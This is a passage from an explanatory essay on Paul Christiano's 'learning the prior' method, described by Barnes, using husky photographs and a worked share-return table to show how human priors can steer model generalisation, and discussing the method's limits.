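### Notes that people can read

Christiano's main answer to these problems was a method he called "learning the prior". In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version based on work with Christiano at OpenAI. The method is to search for written notes that would let an ordinary person predict well without studying the data themselves.

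In Barnes's example, every husky in the training photographs of dogs stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. An ordinary network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean a husky, because that rule fits the training data perfectly. A person would find this rule absurd and would much prefer "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". The method tries to build that preference into the training.

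Let *Z* be the notes, *x* the information about a case and *y* the outcome. The steps are:

1. People judge how plausible various notes are before seeing the data, which gives prior(*Z*).
2. People read some notes and one case, assume the notes are true, and say how likely each outcome is. This gives *P*(*y* | *x*, *Z*).
3. Developers train models to predict both kinds of judgement, because nobody could make millions of them by hand.
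4. A search finds the notes with the highest value of log prior(*Z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *Z*), where the sum runs over all the cases in the data.
5. People use the winning notes to predict a sample of new cases, and a model learns to predict their answers for the rest.

The formula is Bayes' rule written in logarithms. Notes score well if people find them believable and if they would have led people to the right predictions. The models only imitate human judgements on cases like those they trained on, so generalising from old data to new cases relies on what people think is reasonable.

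A small example shows how this might work for share returns. A fund has 1,000 records of heavily indebted companies in the month after a rise in interest rates. The share price rose in 440 of them. By coincidence, it rose in 200 of the 500 records for companies with names beginning with A to M, and in 240 of the other 500. The search considers three sets of notes.

| Notes | Prior | Log prior | Fit to the data | Total |
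|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no pattern, so always say 50% | 0.5 | −0.7 | −693.1 | −693.8 |
| Higher rates hurt indebted companies, so say 45% | 0.1 | −2.3 | −686.1 | −688.4 |
| Say 40% for names from A to M and 48% for the rest | 0.0001 | −9.2 | −682.7 | −691.9 |

The notes about names fit the past best, but people find them so unlikely that the notes about debt win. An ordinary narrow model that used only fit would have chosen the notes about names. If the same proportions held in 10,000 independent cases, the notes about names would fit better by about 35 instead of 3.5, and would win despite their low prior. So the method can accept a pattern that people find strange, but it needs more evidence to do so. Real shares tend to rise and fall together, so that evidence would build up more slowly than in this example.

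Problems arise when the pattern cannot be put into words. To convey everything in Gu and colleagues' best network for predicting share returns, the notes might have to list its roughly 30,000 parameters. Nobody could judge whether such a list was plausible, so the prior would no longer have any effect, and the people would just be running the model by hand.

Notes in ordinary language would have to leave much of this out. In the same study, a regression on three characteristics, simple enough to write on an index card, had less than half the network's R-squared. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, using the regression would raise an investor's average return above cash by about 14%, compared with about a third for the network. Good notes could surely hold more than three characteristics, so this comparison probably overstates the loss, but it does show why a fund might prefer the network.

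Christiano has also acknowledged that a person who has just read the notes may predict less well than one who has spent years practising on the data. Even if the method works, then, it falls short of a patient human who can reflect with the data at hand. He suggested letting the notes grow to the size of a library. Two AI systems would then debate what the library implied about each case, quoting short passages to a human judge who had read almost none of it.

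Barnes suggests extending the notes in another way, by letting *Z* include a neural network with labels that explain its parts. For example, a neuron might be labelled as responding to dogs' ears. She compares this to helping a blind person classify photographs. Written instructions would have to describe every calculation on every pixel, but with working detectors for ears, tails and fur, the person could do the job easily. People would judge whether the labels made sense given how the parts were connected. If a part labelled "husky" responded strongly to a part labelled "snow" but not to the parts for ears and fur, they would reject it.

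Some evidence suggests that this can work for images. OpenAI built Microscope, a collection of pictures showing what the parts of several image networks respond to, and Barnes reports that the team learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by browsing it. But people are very good at seeing, and Barnes is much less sure that labels could help anyone understand a network that predicts how proteins fold. Share returns may be just as difficult, because a part of Gu and colleagues' network might respond to a mixture of company size, recent returns and trading volume that nobody has a word for.

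Christiano later wrote that, to compete with an ordinary network, the notes would probably have to look a lot like the network's own parameters, which he thought might amount to restating the original problem. *notes on learning the prior* sets out further difficulties raised by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving. People can judge whether a few statements fit together, but a large body of notes may contain complicated interactions that nobody sees by looking at a few at a time. In a comment there, Irving says the system could still be safe if what people miss is small enough to fall within the safety margins, or if developers find a way to make the system act only on the part people can understand. A fund that restricted its system in this second way when predicting share returns would give up whatever its network had found beyond the notes, while its competitors could still trade on it.
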